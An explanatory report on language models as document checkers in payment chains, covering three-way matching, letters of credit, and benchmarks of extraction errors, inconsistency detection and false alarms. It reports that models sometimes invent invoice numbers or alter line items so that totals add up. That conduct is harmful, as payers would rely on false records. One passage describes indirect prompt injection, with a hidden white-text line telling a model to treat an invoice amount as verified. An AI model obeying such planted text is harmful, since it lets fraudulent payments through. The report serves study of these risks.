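# Language models as document checkers before payments

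## How a checked document releases a payment

Many payments depend on a document. A company pays a supplier after someone compares the invoice with the order, an insurer settles a claim after someone reads the repair bill, and a bank lends after someone goes through the borrower's accounts. The claimant is the person or firm that submits the document and gets the money if the payer accepts it. The checks between submission and payment form an assurance chain.

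People used to do most of the reading in these chains, while software compared numbers in fixed fields. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also read free text, tables and scanned pages, and payers have begun to give them some of this work. A clearance is a report from a human or machine checker that it found no problem in a document. It can cover only what the checker looked at, which is usually paperwork.

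### One invoice, from submission to transfer

Suppose a US government agency orders 40 office chairs at $250 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for $10,000. Federal purchasing is a useful example because its rules are public and assign each step to someone. Private firms follow much the same steps, often with fewer people.

The supplier writes the invoice, so every figure on it initially comes from the party asking to be paid. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Payment documentation and process* (2026), the invoice must show the supplier's name and address, a date and invoice number, the contract number, the description, quantity and price of the goods, and the shipping and payment terms. It must also name the person who will receive the payment, and that name must match the contract. If something is missing, the agency's billing office has seven days to return the invoice with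 reasons, or three days for meat or fish contracts.

Next, a clerk types the supplier, the invoice number, the quantity of 40, the $250 unit price and the $10,000 total into an accounting system, or software extracts them. People who handle the payment later may work from these fields and never open the invoice. If a line at the foot of the invoice describes the chairs as refurbished and the system has no field for it, anyone relying on the fields won't see it.

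The next step is the three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the record of delivery and the invoice. Washington OFM's *Three-way match*, a glossary entry from the state's budget and accounting office, gives the aim as keeping agencies from overspending or paying for items that never arrived. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an invoice that doesn't match goes to an exceptions folder, and payment stops until someone resolves the difference, for instance with a corrected invoice or a change to the order.

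Of the three records, only the delivery record shows what arrived. The order shows what the agency wanted, and the invoice shows what the supplier wants to be paid. The federal rule calls for a receiving report in which a named official, normally the only person in the process who sees the goods, signs for the quantity accepted and the date.

Payers don't always require a receiving report for each payment. The University of Georgia's *Receiving Job Aid* requires one for all services and for goods orders of $2,500 or more, while smaller goods orders need only the order and invoice. By contrast, under Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, consulting and repairs have no receiving report, so the finance office compares only the order and invoice. At El Paso, a contract with recurring monthly charges needs one receipt at the start of the fiscal year, and the department must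 report it if the vendor stops coming. In all these cases, the comparison can show that the bill matches the order, but not that the vendor delivered the goods or did the work.

Even after a full match, someone has to read the file to check whether the price was sensible, whether the agency has already paid the bill under another invoice number, and whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, gives part of this job to the contracting officer. Under its supplement to the federal rule, also titled *Payment documentation and process*, that officer must review whether the amounts fit the contract and "represent prudent business transactions".

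After the documents are checked, a certifying officer approves the payment. Under the Department of Defense's *Commercial Payment Vouchers and Supporting Documentation* (2024), this officer attests that the payment is "legal, correct, and proper" and is personally liable for the money if it was not. The officer relies on a payment voucher supported by the contract, receiving report and invoice. A different official, the disbursing officer, makes the transfer and may do so only on a certified voucher.

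*Separation of Duties*, a US government rule for purchase cards, quotes the Defense Department's call for a "four-way separation" of contracting, receiving, certifying and disbursing, so that no one person controls a whole transaction. This makes it hard for an insider to steal alone, but it also means that everyone who handles the transaction after delivery relies on someone else's record. If the receiving official signs for 40 chairs when only 36 arrived, all three records agree, the certifying officer certifies the payment, and the agency pays $1,000 for four chairs it does not have.

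### Letters of credit, expenses, loans and milestones

Payment under a letter of credit doesn't even require a receiving official. An exporter who doesn't trust a foreign buyer to pay can ask for a promise from the buyer's bank to pay if the exporter presents certain documents, typically an invoice, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. The usual rules are the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), which bankers call UCP 600.

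Under article 5, banks "deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Article 14 gives the bank at most five banking days to decide, "on the basis of the documents alone", whether they appear on their face to comply with the credit. Data in one document need not be identical to data in another, but must not conflict with it. The commercial invoice must describe the goods as the credit does, while other documents may use general terms. If the credit contains a condition but names no document that would prove it, the bank ignores the condition. Once the buyer's bank determines that the documents comply, article 15 requires it to pay. If it wants to refuse, it must give notice in time.

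If the crates hold scrap wood instead of the 40 chairs, a bank examiner who clears a flawless set of documents has still done the job correctly. Letters of credit work this way by design, because banks have no way to inspect the crates and exporters would not want payment to depend on a banker's judgment of the goods. Checking the documents is therefore an unusually pure reading task, which is presumably one reason banks have tried for years to automate it.

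The task still involves some judgement. Trade Finance Global, a finance broker and publisher, says in its guide to discrepancies that the exporter and the buyer usually each have a bank examining the papers, and that most reviews take under 48 hours. A discrepancy does not always lead to refusal. If the credit asks for six copies and the exporter sends five, the bank may make the sixth itself. In more serious cases, the buyer's bank can ask the buyer to waive the discrepancy.

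Expense claims have a different weakness, which is that the same person often buys, receives and claims for the item. An employee who claims for a train ticket, for example, usually bought it and used it too. The purchase-card rule addresses a similar problem by requiring someone outside the transaction to accept any purchase the cardholder initiates. This works for a laptop, which the outsider can inspect, but is not much help with a dinner that has already been eaten.

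A lender pays out a loan before the borrower has done anything in return. The loan file may hold accounts, tax returns, contracts and a valuation of the collateral, and the checker has to judge from these whether the borrower will repay. The checker can't match the documents against a delivery, but the lender can ask the tax office or the valuer directly.

A milestone payment falls due when a contractor reports that a stage of the work is complete. For these payments, the GSA supplement requires more than checking documents, because the contracting officer must ensure that payments are "commensurate with physical and technical progress". A progress report can be tidy and consistent even if the foundations have not been laid, so somebody has to know the state of the site.

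### Four jobs for a model

"AI checks the invoices" can mean at least four things, with very different risks: a model can extract data, sort files for review, advise an approver, or release the payment itself. There is little public evidence of actual use in 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from companies describing their own products. These accounts are decent evidence that a tool exists, but they don't reliably show how often it is right.

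In extraction, the model fills in the fields that a clerk would otherwise type. GSA's inventory of AI uses includes a pilot prototype that pulls structured data out of PDF, Excel and Word files about IT purchases. These are procurement documents, not invoices, but the work is similar. For letters of credit, an undated Trade Finance Global article on language models suggests using a model to pick out the beneficiary, amount and expiry date, then compare them with the other documents, though it says a simple rule-based system might be enough for some shipping documents.

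A model's sorting determines which files a person will read closely. The model doesn't formally approve anything, but its sorting can settle the outcome because a file in the easy pile may get only a glance, or no reading at all. HSBC's Smart Checking system for trade documents, which the bank uses in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, seems to divide the work this way. According to Atkins (2026), in *HSBC goes proprietary on AI trade doc checking*, the system handles repetitive, high-volume tasks and specialists deal with exceptions. It is unclear whether a language model reads the documents, since HSBC speaks only of "proprietary AI" and declined to answer questions about the system. Most other large trade banks buy from specialist suppliers; JP Morgan and Lloyds, for example, chose Cleareye. Standard Chartered announced an AI document checker with IBM in 2019, but Atkins found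 it unclear whether the bank still uses it.

An advising model reads the file and gives the approver a finding or a recommendation. One of the few accounts from a user concerns Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners and relies on letters of credit and guarantees when selling to public hospitals. *How a global medtech firm is using AI in trade finance* (Messenger, 2026) describes its work with the software firm Komgo, whose generative tools draft letters of credit from invoices or orders, answer questions about large datasets, and compare new clauses with company policy to flag problems. Healthineers cared most about saving time on routine reporting, which is not closely tied to the decision to pay. For loans, *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026), a case study by the consultancy EY, describes a global bank that used AI to make its document review faster and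 more consistent.

The last job, releasing payment, reached live use in October 2026. The payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced what they call the first live pilot in which AI agents, meaning models that can operate other software, start and complete invoice payments on suppliers' billing websites. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) specifies that the agents pay invoices the buyer has already approved. The agent therefore replaces the clerk who logs in and pays, while the certifying officer still approves the payment. Demand looks moderate so far. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), 31% wanted AI from their bank to track bills and 21% wanted it to pay them. These figures don't measure how many businesses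 use AI for either task.

These jobs could also merge. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. For the chairs, a single system would do the ordering, matching, approving and paying, which the four-way separation exists to prevent.

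### Measuring a check

Take 100 invoices, 10 of them faulty, and a checker that either flags or clears each one.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all submitted documents that are faulty, in this case 10%. Recall is the share of faulty documents that the checker detects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two, which the checker cleared, are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that the checker flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Some tests count individual errors instead of documents, so a file with five errors counts five times in the recall.

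Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a checker, because one that cleared every invoice would be right about 90 out of 100 and catch none of the faulty ones.

The base rate also affects how often a flag is correct. In the table, 8 of the 17 flags are correct, so a reviewer who follows them up finds a real fault about half the time. If only 1% of invoices are faulty, the same checker catches 8 of the 10 faulty ones in a batch of 1,000 and raises 99 false alarms. Only about one flag in 13 is then correct, so a reviewer will find the checker far more annoying.

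### Four kinds of faulty document

A single recall figure hides the most important thing about a check, namely which faults it can see.

An honest error is an unintended mistake, such as when a supplier bills for 40 chairs after shipping 36, or multiplies wrongly. *Avoiding common LC discrepancies* (Fornt, 2026) lists common errors in letters of credit, including wrong currencies and prices, missing signatures, wrong shipment dates, and quantities that differ between the invoice and the bill of lading. Errors like these tend to leave a conflict somewhere in the documents, because whoever made the mistake did not change the rest to match.

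A disguised misstatement is a misleading account whose figures agree with one another. For example, a supplier might ship 40 cheaper chairs that look like the ones ordered and bill for the better model. The order, receiving report and invoice would all match. To detect this, a checker needs either a fact from outside the file or a good sense of what is implausible inside it.

A forgery is a document that someone fabricated or altered, such as a delivery note with a copied signature or a genuine invoice with a new bank account number. The evidence of forgery may be in the image, the file's history or the supposed issuer's records, and a checker that works only from extracted fields has no access to any of these.

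An embedded instruction is text placed in a document to influence a model that reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, an invoice might include an instruction in white type to treat the amount as already verified. A clerk would not notice the line, or would find it very odd. This fault served no purpose before models began reading the documents, and it can occur alongside any of the other faults.

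If the eight faulty invoices that were flagged in the table were honest errors and the two that were missed were disguised misstatements, recall is still 80% overall, but it is 100% for honest errors and zero for disguised misstatements. Disguised misstatements made up 2 of the 100 invoices before the check and make up 2 of the 83 cleared invoices, a slightly larger share.

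## Detecting errors in financial documents

Of the four kinds of faulty document, those with honest errors should be the easiest for a model to catch, because they usually contain two figures that don't match. But the model may misread one figure so that the two appear to match, or read both correctly and fail to connect them. It can also report a conflict where there isn't one, which becomes a problem if it happens on every document.

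### Errors that disappear during extraction

A model must first extract the information from a document, often from an image of it. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *From Recognition to Reasoning* with ReceiptBench, a collection of 10,656 real receipts, tickets, hotel bills and similar documents, nearly all in English. The model reads each image and fills in 19 fields, including the seller, invoice number, date, currency, total and list of individual charges. The researchers held back 2,000 images for the test and compared the model's entries with human annotations.

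The researchers scored the entries with F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of a checker's answers that are correct. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value for either one lowers the score. GPT-5 scored 0.71 overall and 0.49 on the list of charges, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.74 and 0.58. Scoring on the list was strict, since a charge counted only if the amount matched to within 0.05 and the description was close enough. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0.80 overall after the researchers trained it on the same kind of receipts.

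For a payment check, the type of mistake matters more than these averages. Wang and colleagues found that models, particularly Gemini-3-Pro, sometimes changed the price of a line item or added a tax line that was not on the document to make the items add up to the total. When the document had no visible total, models added up the items and entered the result as if it were printed on the document.

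Suppose the chair supplier bills $10,000 for the chairs and $400 for delivery, but writes a total of $10,900. A simple program that adds up the extracted lines should catch the extra $500. But if the extraction model has changed the delivery charge to $900, or invented a $500 tax, the lines add up and the program passes the invoice. Anyone who opened the original would see the mistake, but people who handle the invoice later may see only the extracted fields. Filling in a missing total is a milder version of the same problem, because a payer might want to query an invoice without a total, and after extraction it looks complete.

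Other errors in ReceiptBench would also interfere with later checks. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible one. Payers use invoice numbers to catch bills they have already paid, so a made-up number could let the same bill through twice. Models also tended to read "$" as US dollars without checking whether the seller's address was in Canada or Australia, and they swapped day and month in dates such as 02/03/24. In a breakdown of errors, Gemini-3-Pro made up information 516 times, compared with 248 for a trained Qwen model, whose most common failure was leaving a field empty. An empty field at least gives someone a reason to look at the document. The breakdown doesn't count altered prices and invented taxes separately, so it is hard to say how often those errors would get past a check.

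Company accounts add the problem of scale. A table may show "532" with a note somewhere above it that all amounts are in millions, and a model that misses the note is wrong by a factor of a million. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes a study in which Marcelo Farr and three other academics had AI pull numbers from 5,000 annual reports for 2014 to 2023. The error rate was 18.24% with plain text, 15.75% with HTML, the format of web pages, and 9.19% with XBRL, a format in which the company gives every figure a machine-readable label and states the amount in full dollars. XBRL almost eliminated scale errors, but other errors remained.

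Invented numbers were rare in that study, at under 2% when the model had the filing to work from. More often, the model took a real number from the wrong line or gave it at the wrong magnitude. These errors are arguably worse for a reviewer, because a number that appears in the filing looks right. Errors were more common for large and complex companies and in footnotes. Newer models didn't reliably make fewer errors. According to Lugo, when the researchers reran the analysis with a newer version of Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

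Even the 9.19% error rate with XBRL labels is high for a file with many figures. If a lender needs 20 numbers from a borrower's accounts and each independently has that chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong number is about 85%. Errors probably cluster in difficult filings, which would lower that figure. But a borrower's accounts may well arrive as a PDF without XBRL labels, which would probably make errors more likely.

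### Planted inconsistencies in long reports

Once a model has the right figures, it has to find the ones that disagree. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) describes FIND, a test built at Kensho, S&P Global's AI company. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 500 professionally prepared documents. Creating and reviewing each example took about two hours. The researchers set aside 125 for development and used 375 for the test, split evenly between US labor statistics reports, S&P's analyses of pending bond deals, companies' quarterly reports, disclosures by municipalities that issue bonds, and non-fiction books.

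The median document is about 60 pages long, or 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and a quarter are roughly 130 pages or longer. Some of the planted errors are easy to see once pointed out. One document gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 in a sentence and $38,813,163 in a table. A school district's enrolment table shows a total of 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. Other errors take some knowledge of accounting to spot, such as a quarterly report that puts revenue expected after more than a year under short-term liabilities. The test set contains 204 numeric inconsistencies, 108 structural ones (such as a reference to the wrong table) and 63 conceptual ones.

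The model receives the document and a request to list every inconsistency and the conflicting passages. A second model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether the list includes the planted inconsistency. In a sample of 200, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of human graders. The score measures only recall, so incorrect items on the list don't lower it. The table gives the percentage of planted inconsistencies each model found. The results for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 come from a later update, Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

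| Model | Labor reports | Bond analyses | Quarterly reports | Bond disclosures | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 83 | 84 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 72 | 69 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 67 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 71 | 61 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 53 | 47 | 37 | 39 | 51 |

GPT-5 found 64% of the planted errors and GPT-5.5 found 76%, which cut the share missed by a third. These averages are lowered by the books in the set, which people don't rely on to make payments. Without the books, GPT-5 found about 68% and GPT-5.5 about 80%. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 were available by December 2026, so 76% shouldn't be read as the limit. Still, GPT-5.5 missed two in five of the errors in bond disclosures, which are probably the documents in the set most like a thick loan file.

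Document length seems to be much of the reason models miss errors. Labor reports average 10,000 tokens and bond disclosures 123,000. After controlling for the type of document and the type of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both lost about 2.6 points of recall for every additional 10,000 tokens. On that trend, recall would be 26 points lower for a file 100,000 tokens longer. This is a correlation, and longer documents may also be harder in other ways. The models did not run out of room for their answers, however, so output limits don't explain the missed errors.

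Long documents are hard to check partly because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of pages. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) calls this a combinatorial explosion. An invoice with 10 figures has 45 pairs that could conflict, while a report with 1,000 figures has 499,500, not counting checks of whether several figures add up to another. Splitting the report into short pieces would make each piece easier to read, but two conflicting figures on pages 5 and 90 would then be in different pieces.

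FIND may also slightly overstate how well models detect errors. The experts mostly placed their inconsistencies in the first half of a document, with the conflicting passages on average 30% of the way through, and Kensho lists evidence that appears late in a document among models' remaining weaknesses. Errors spread evenly through a document would presumably be harder to find.

### Errors that were already in the documents

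The researchers at first underestimated the models, because the models listed many inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Many of these turned out to be real. The experts graded the other inconsistencies GPT-5 reported in a sample of 25 documents from each source and judged 52.5% of them to be genuine, or about two thirds counting near misses that would still help an editor. On research papers, around 70% were genuine. Kensho estimates that the models found about one previously undiscovered inconsistency per financial document, in reports that professionals had already prepared and published.

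Experts can disagree about what counts as an inconsistency. When two experts graded the same findings, they initially agreed only 59% of the time and had to settle the rest by discussion. So a result like "half the flags were right" depends partly on how strict the grader is.

GPT-5 produced two or three findings per document, each pointing to particular passages. This is useful to a human reviewer, since experts told the researchers that checking only the tables in an annual report takes about four hours. It's less clear what a payer should do with the findings if any one of them stops the payment. FIND has no set of financial documents known to be free of errors, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. And if the average published report contains a real inconsistency, a strict checker could hold up most files even if all its findings were correct. Someone would have to decide which inconsistencies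 matter to the payment.

For a smaller test in the same paper, Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found errors during their normal work. The best models found 7% to 11% of these errors, compared with over 60% of the planted ones.

The most likely explanation is that most of the analysts' errors were wrong sums in long tables. Establishing one of them took 19 separate passages on average, compared with about five for a planted error. Adding up a column of 18 entries without dropping any is harder than seeing that two numbers differ. The researchers only prompted the models. A model that could copy the table into a program and have the program add it up might do far better, provided it copied the table correctly. The estimate is also rough because it is based on 45 reports. But these errors occurred naturally, whereas the GPT-5.5 score is for planted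 errors, so anyone who quotes FIND's 64% or 76% as the share of real errors a model will catch should know about them.

### Sound statements flagged as faulty

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measures both missed errors and false alarms. Panda used the annual filings of 43 large US companies to assemble a shortened balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement for each, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. Panda then made faulty versions by changing a single figure, usually by between 0.5% and 20%. Some changes meant that the figures within one statement no longer added up. Others made two statements disagree, for instance about net income, or altered a figure carried over from the previous year.

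The main comparison used 105 cases, 43 sound and 62 faulty. Every model got the same checklist of relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Panda ran the tests in March and May 2026 and obtained complete results for 14 models.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (no model) | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
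| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the sound statements, and seven of those flagged every statement. Those seven have perfect recall but are useless under this prompt, because they don't distinguish faulty statements from sound ones. Their accuracy of 59% is the share of statements that were faulty.

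GPT-4.1 reported an error in Cisco's correct figures because the balance sheet it checked was incomplete. One question on the checklist was whether cash, accounts receivable and inventory add up to total current assets. On Cisco's shortened balance sheet, those three came to $18.2 billion and total current assets were $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 did the addition correctly and reported the $16.8 billion gap as an error. But Cisco has other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, which the shortened version left out while keeping the company's real total.

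GPT-4.1 made the same mistake with Amazon's statements. It flagged the difference between income before tax minus tax, which came to $60.9 billion, and net income, which was $77.7 billion. Items omitted from the short version, such as Amazon's share of profits from companies it partly owns, explain the difference. Panda reviewed all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that in 39 the model had done the arithmetic correctly but treated a missing line as an error, so a calculator wouldn't have helped. GPT-4.1 cleared only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to roughly add up. It described Berkshire's statements as consistent within the level of detail given, a caution missing from all 41 false alarms.

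The checklist made this error more likely because it listed sums that don't hold in abbreviated accounts, though an experienced accountant would have objected to the checklist. Panda wrote a second version that tells the model not to assume that the visible lines make up the whole subtotal. This version might remove most of the false alarms, but Panda did not run it across the models. One model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged everything under two other prompts that had no checklist, which is weak evidence that the checklist was not the only cause. The false-alarm rates in the table are for these models with this prompt.

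Payers could easily recreate the problem. If an accounting system has fields for quantity, unit price and total but none for delivery, a correct invoice for 40 chairs at $250 each plus $400 for delivery is recorded as 40, $250 and $10,400. A model that is given only these fields and told to check that quantity times unit price equals the total will wrongly flag the invoice.

### One model's good result

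Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception in the table, with no misses and no false alarms, but part of its recall came from a flaw in the test. A change of half a percent turns $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement where every other figure is in whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited the decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the others, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of 62 errors, still without a false alarm. Qwen 3 235B fell from 94% to 84%. The results with rounding are the ones to use, because a bookkeeper's mistake is normally in the same format as the other figures.

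Some of the 13 missed errors may have been impossible to find. Changing Cisco's inventory by 2% still leaves the visible current assets about $16.8 billion short of the total, and the omitted lines could explain the new gap as easily as the old one. Panda removed cases in which the altered line did not appear in the statement, but this does not exclude visible lines that nothing else on the page can confirm. Real documents also have such lines. For example, a wrong unit price on an invoice may be consistent with everything else on the page, and only the purchase order would reveal it.

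Panda's test produced no false alarms on 43 sound statements, but the sample is too small to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2% at the 95% confidence level. If 1% of statements are faulty, every flag is correct when the false-alarm rate is zero, but only about one in 11 is correct when the rate is 8.2%.

The good result does not hold for Claude models in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer, wrongly flagged all 43 sound statements. This result and the Gemini rerun in the study of annual reports suggest fairly strongly that a payer should test a checker again after every upgrade. The runs were not perfectly matched, since Panda reached the newer Claude and GPT models through command-line tools with their own default settings, and told the GPT models not to use any tools. Panda also used Claude for help with the code, analysis and writing, and reports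 no affiliation with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### Fixed rules on the same statements

The first row of the table gives results for an ordinary program that checks 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, and whether net income is the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. It never raised a false alarm, but only because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in the sound data. It caught 53% of the full collection of 1,942 errors.

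The program caught every conflict between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums and 14% of errors involving the previous year. At the tightest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it. It caught a change of half a percent when it had a rule for the relationship, but missed a change of 20% when it had none.

When Panda added rules to the program, extending it to 30 relationships, its recall and false-alarm rate both rose to 100%. One of the added rules assumed that capital expenditure makes up all the cash a company spends on investing. This can be off by more than 1,000% in sound accounts because companies also buy other firms and securities. GPT-4.1 had failed in the same way for the same reason.

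A language model is useful for this task if it can identify which sums should hold in a given document. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79% on rounded figures, against 52% for the rules, which suggests that at least one model could do some of this. However, the test used only one prompt and 105 cases. Each faulty case also contained a single random change with everything around it left intact, which makes errors easier to find for any checker that looks for conflicts. *SEC-FinTables*, by Ke, Wu and colleagues, presents a larger collection of similar material, with 103,395 real and altered tables for testing whether models detect disagreements between totals and their components.

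### Which errors stay hard

FIND and FinVerBench mostly concern numbers that don't agree. Financial documents also contain impossible dates, misused terms and contradictory clauses. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers these errors in FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mainly Chinese documents, from research reports to contracts, with 4,123 inserted errors.

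The researchers divided the errors into three levels. A general-knowledge error, such as the date February 30, takes no financial training to spot. A financial-knowledge error does, for example when a price-to-earnings ratio is called a price-to-book ratio. Spotting a reasoning error requires connecting different parts of the document, as when the text gives growth as 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%. A model got credit only if it identified the sentence containing the error and named the type of error correctly.

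GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the best overall F1 of the models tested, at 48%. Human reviewers scored higher, at 64%, but were not better in every respect.

| Type of error | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

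GPT-4o found more errors than the human reviewers did at every level. Its F1 score was lower because most of its flags were wrong, while more than four in five of the reviewers' flags were right. The reviewers still missed more than half of the reasoning errors. He and colleagues used GPT-4o itself to write the errors and to filter out unsuitable ones before human experts made the final selection. This is a reason to discount GPT-4o's recall somewhat, since a model may well be better at finding errors of a kind that it would produce.

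Nearly every model had its lowest F1 on reasoning errors. Longer documents lowered scores here too, from 40% at about 2,500 words to 17% at about 50,000. But only 18% of the errors in 50 real financial documents that the researchers used for comparison required reasoning across the document, while 55% were of the general-knowledge type. Training on this specific task raised the F1 of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by almost 11 points, whereas Fin-R1, which was trained on other financial tasks, did worse than the general model it was built from.

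### Detecting, explaining and correcting

A payer may want more from a checker than a yes or no. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separately tested some of the abilities this requires by giving 13 models three different tasks. Its 1,102 cases involve real errors in companies' XBRL filings and come from error messages that an industry data-quality committee issued between 2020 and 2024.

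In the first task, the model had to find labels that a company had attached to the wrong kind of figure. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but its first 20 answers included a correct one in only 12% of cases. In the second, the researchers named two items whose relationship was wrong and offered three possible descriptions of the error, and GPT-4o chose correctly 92% of the time. The third task was to read off a reported value and calculate what it should have been, and no model scored above 14%. The 92% score, the one most likely to appear in a sales presentation, does not measure error detection, because the model was told that there was an error and where it was.

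These results probably understate what the models could do, and they are certainly weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words, which leaves little room for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Qwen3-32B scored zero on the first two tasks. Fin-o1-14B, which had the best score on the calculation, failed to give its answer in the required format in 71% of cases. The later *Herculean* (2026), a test for AI agents, includes an auditing task in which the model can look up the official definition of a label and the sums it belongs to, which is closer to how a human auditor would work. The test cases came from the committee's messages, which are generated by fixed rules, so a conventional program had already found every one of these errors.

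*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier benchmark that tested whether models could both find and correct errors. It used 371 financial statements from large companies, with matching transaction records written by GPT-4 because real ones are confidential. GPT-4 then inserted errors such as a missing row, a wrong amount or an item in the wrong category. The tested model had to say whether the statement was wrong, identify the error, explain how to resolve it, cite the accounting standard it broke, and produce a corrected table.

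In a sample of 150 statements with one error each, GPT-4 flagged every statement, and in a separate test it flagged none of the error-free ones. It identified the type of error 90% of the time and the faulty entry 74%. Its first choice of accounting standard was right in 26% of cases. Only 4% of its audits succeeded at every stage.

The perfect detection score is surprising given FinVerBench, where much newer models flagged everything. One difference is that the model here had the underlying transactions, so it could check the statement against them instead of guessing what the missing lines might contain. It also seems likely that the errors were easy to detect, since the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo had a perfect score as well. The 4% score is harsh because the corrected table had to match the reference almost character for character, so an otherwise good audit could fail over a difference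 in layout. Even without that requirement, the model would get the type, the entry and the standard all right only about 17% of the time if the stages were independent.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would surely cite standards better. But the stages are not equally important to a payer. A payer can hold a payment once an error is detected. To send an invoice back to the supplier with reasons, as the federal rule requires when something is missing, the payer must know which entry is wrong. Often no reader can correct the entry, because resolving an inconsistency tends to require information from outside the document, as Lovering and colleagues point out. If the invoice lists 40 chairs and the receiving report lists 36, a model can find the conflict in seconds, but someone still has to count the chairs.

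## Detecting errors in technical documents

Many payments depend on documents that certify technical work, which takes training to assess. Examples are research reports, engineering calculations, inspection records, and reports that a contractor has finished a stage of construction. A checker can look for inconsistent figures, but most of what the payer needs to know depends on facts outside the document, such as whether a test method was suitable or whether anyone carried out the test.

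Suppose a builder will receive $200,000 once a warehouse floor is strong enough. A laboratory crushes three samples of the concrete after 28 days and reports strengths of 31, 33 and 32 megapascals (a unit of pressure), an average of 32 against a required 30. A model can easily confirm the average. It needs the contract to know that 30 is the right requirement, and it needs the relevant standard or some knowledge of engineering to notice an unsuitable test method. It cannot confirm from the report alone that the samples came from this floor.

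Someone who never took a sample could type the same numbers as someone who did. An invented report may even be tidier than an honest one, since its author chooses the results and has no messy site records to copy from. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated tables, makes the related point that older checks for suspect research data, which look for impossible averages or odd patterns of digits, were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

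*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) covers 13 failures of quality documents, and routine document checks uncovered none of them. The sample includes only extreme cases, however, so it leaves out problems that routine checks caught. Seven of the failures came to light because the company reported itself. In nine, the problem arose when someone created the evidence, and later stages passed it on. In one case, Toyota submitted pedestrian-safety data from impacts at 65 degrees where the regulation called for 50. Toyota considered its test harsher, but a checker could spot the deviation only by knowing the regulation.

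### Errors that authors have admitted

Research papers provide the best measurements of error detection because they are public, readers criticise them openly, and authors sometimes correct or withdraw them. Automated checking began well before language models. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts how a program called statcheck recalculated roughly 250,000 p-values, which indicate how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it checked. The program only compared each p-value with the statistics reported beside it, so it needed no knowledge of the research.

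*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged a total of 91 errors, from faulty proofs to reused images. Each model had to list the errors and their locations. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

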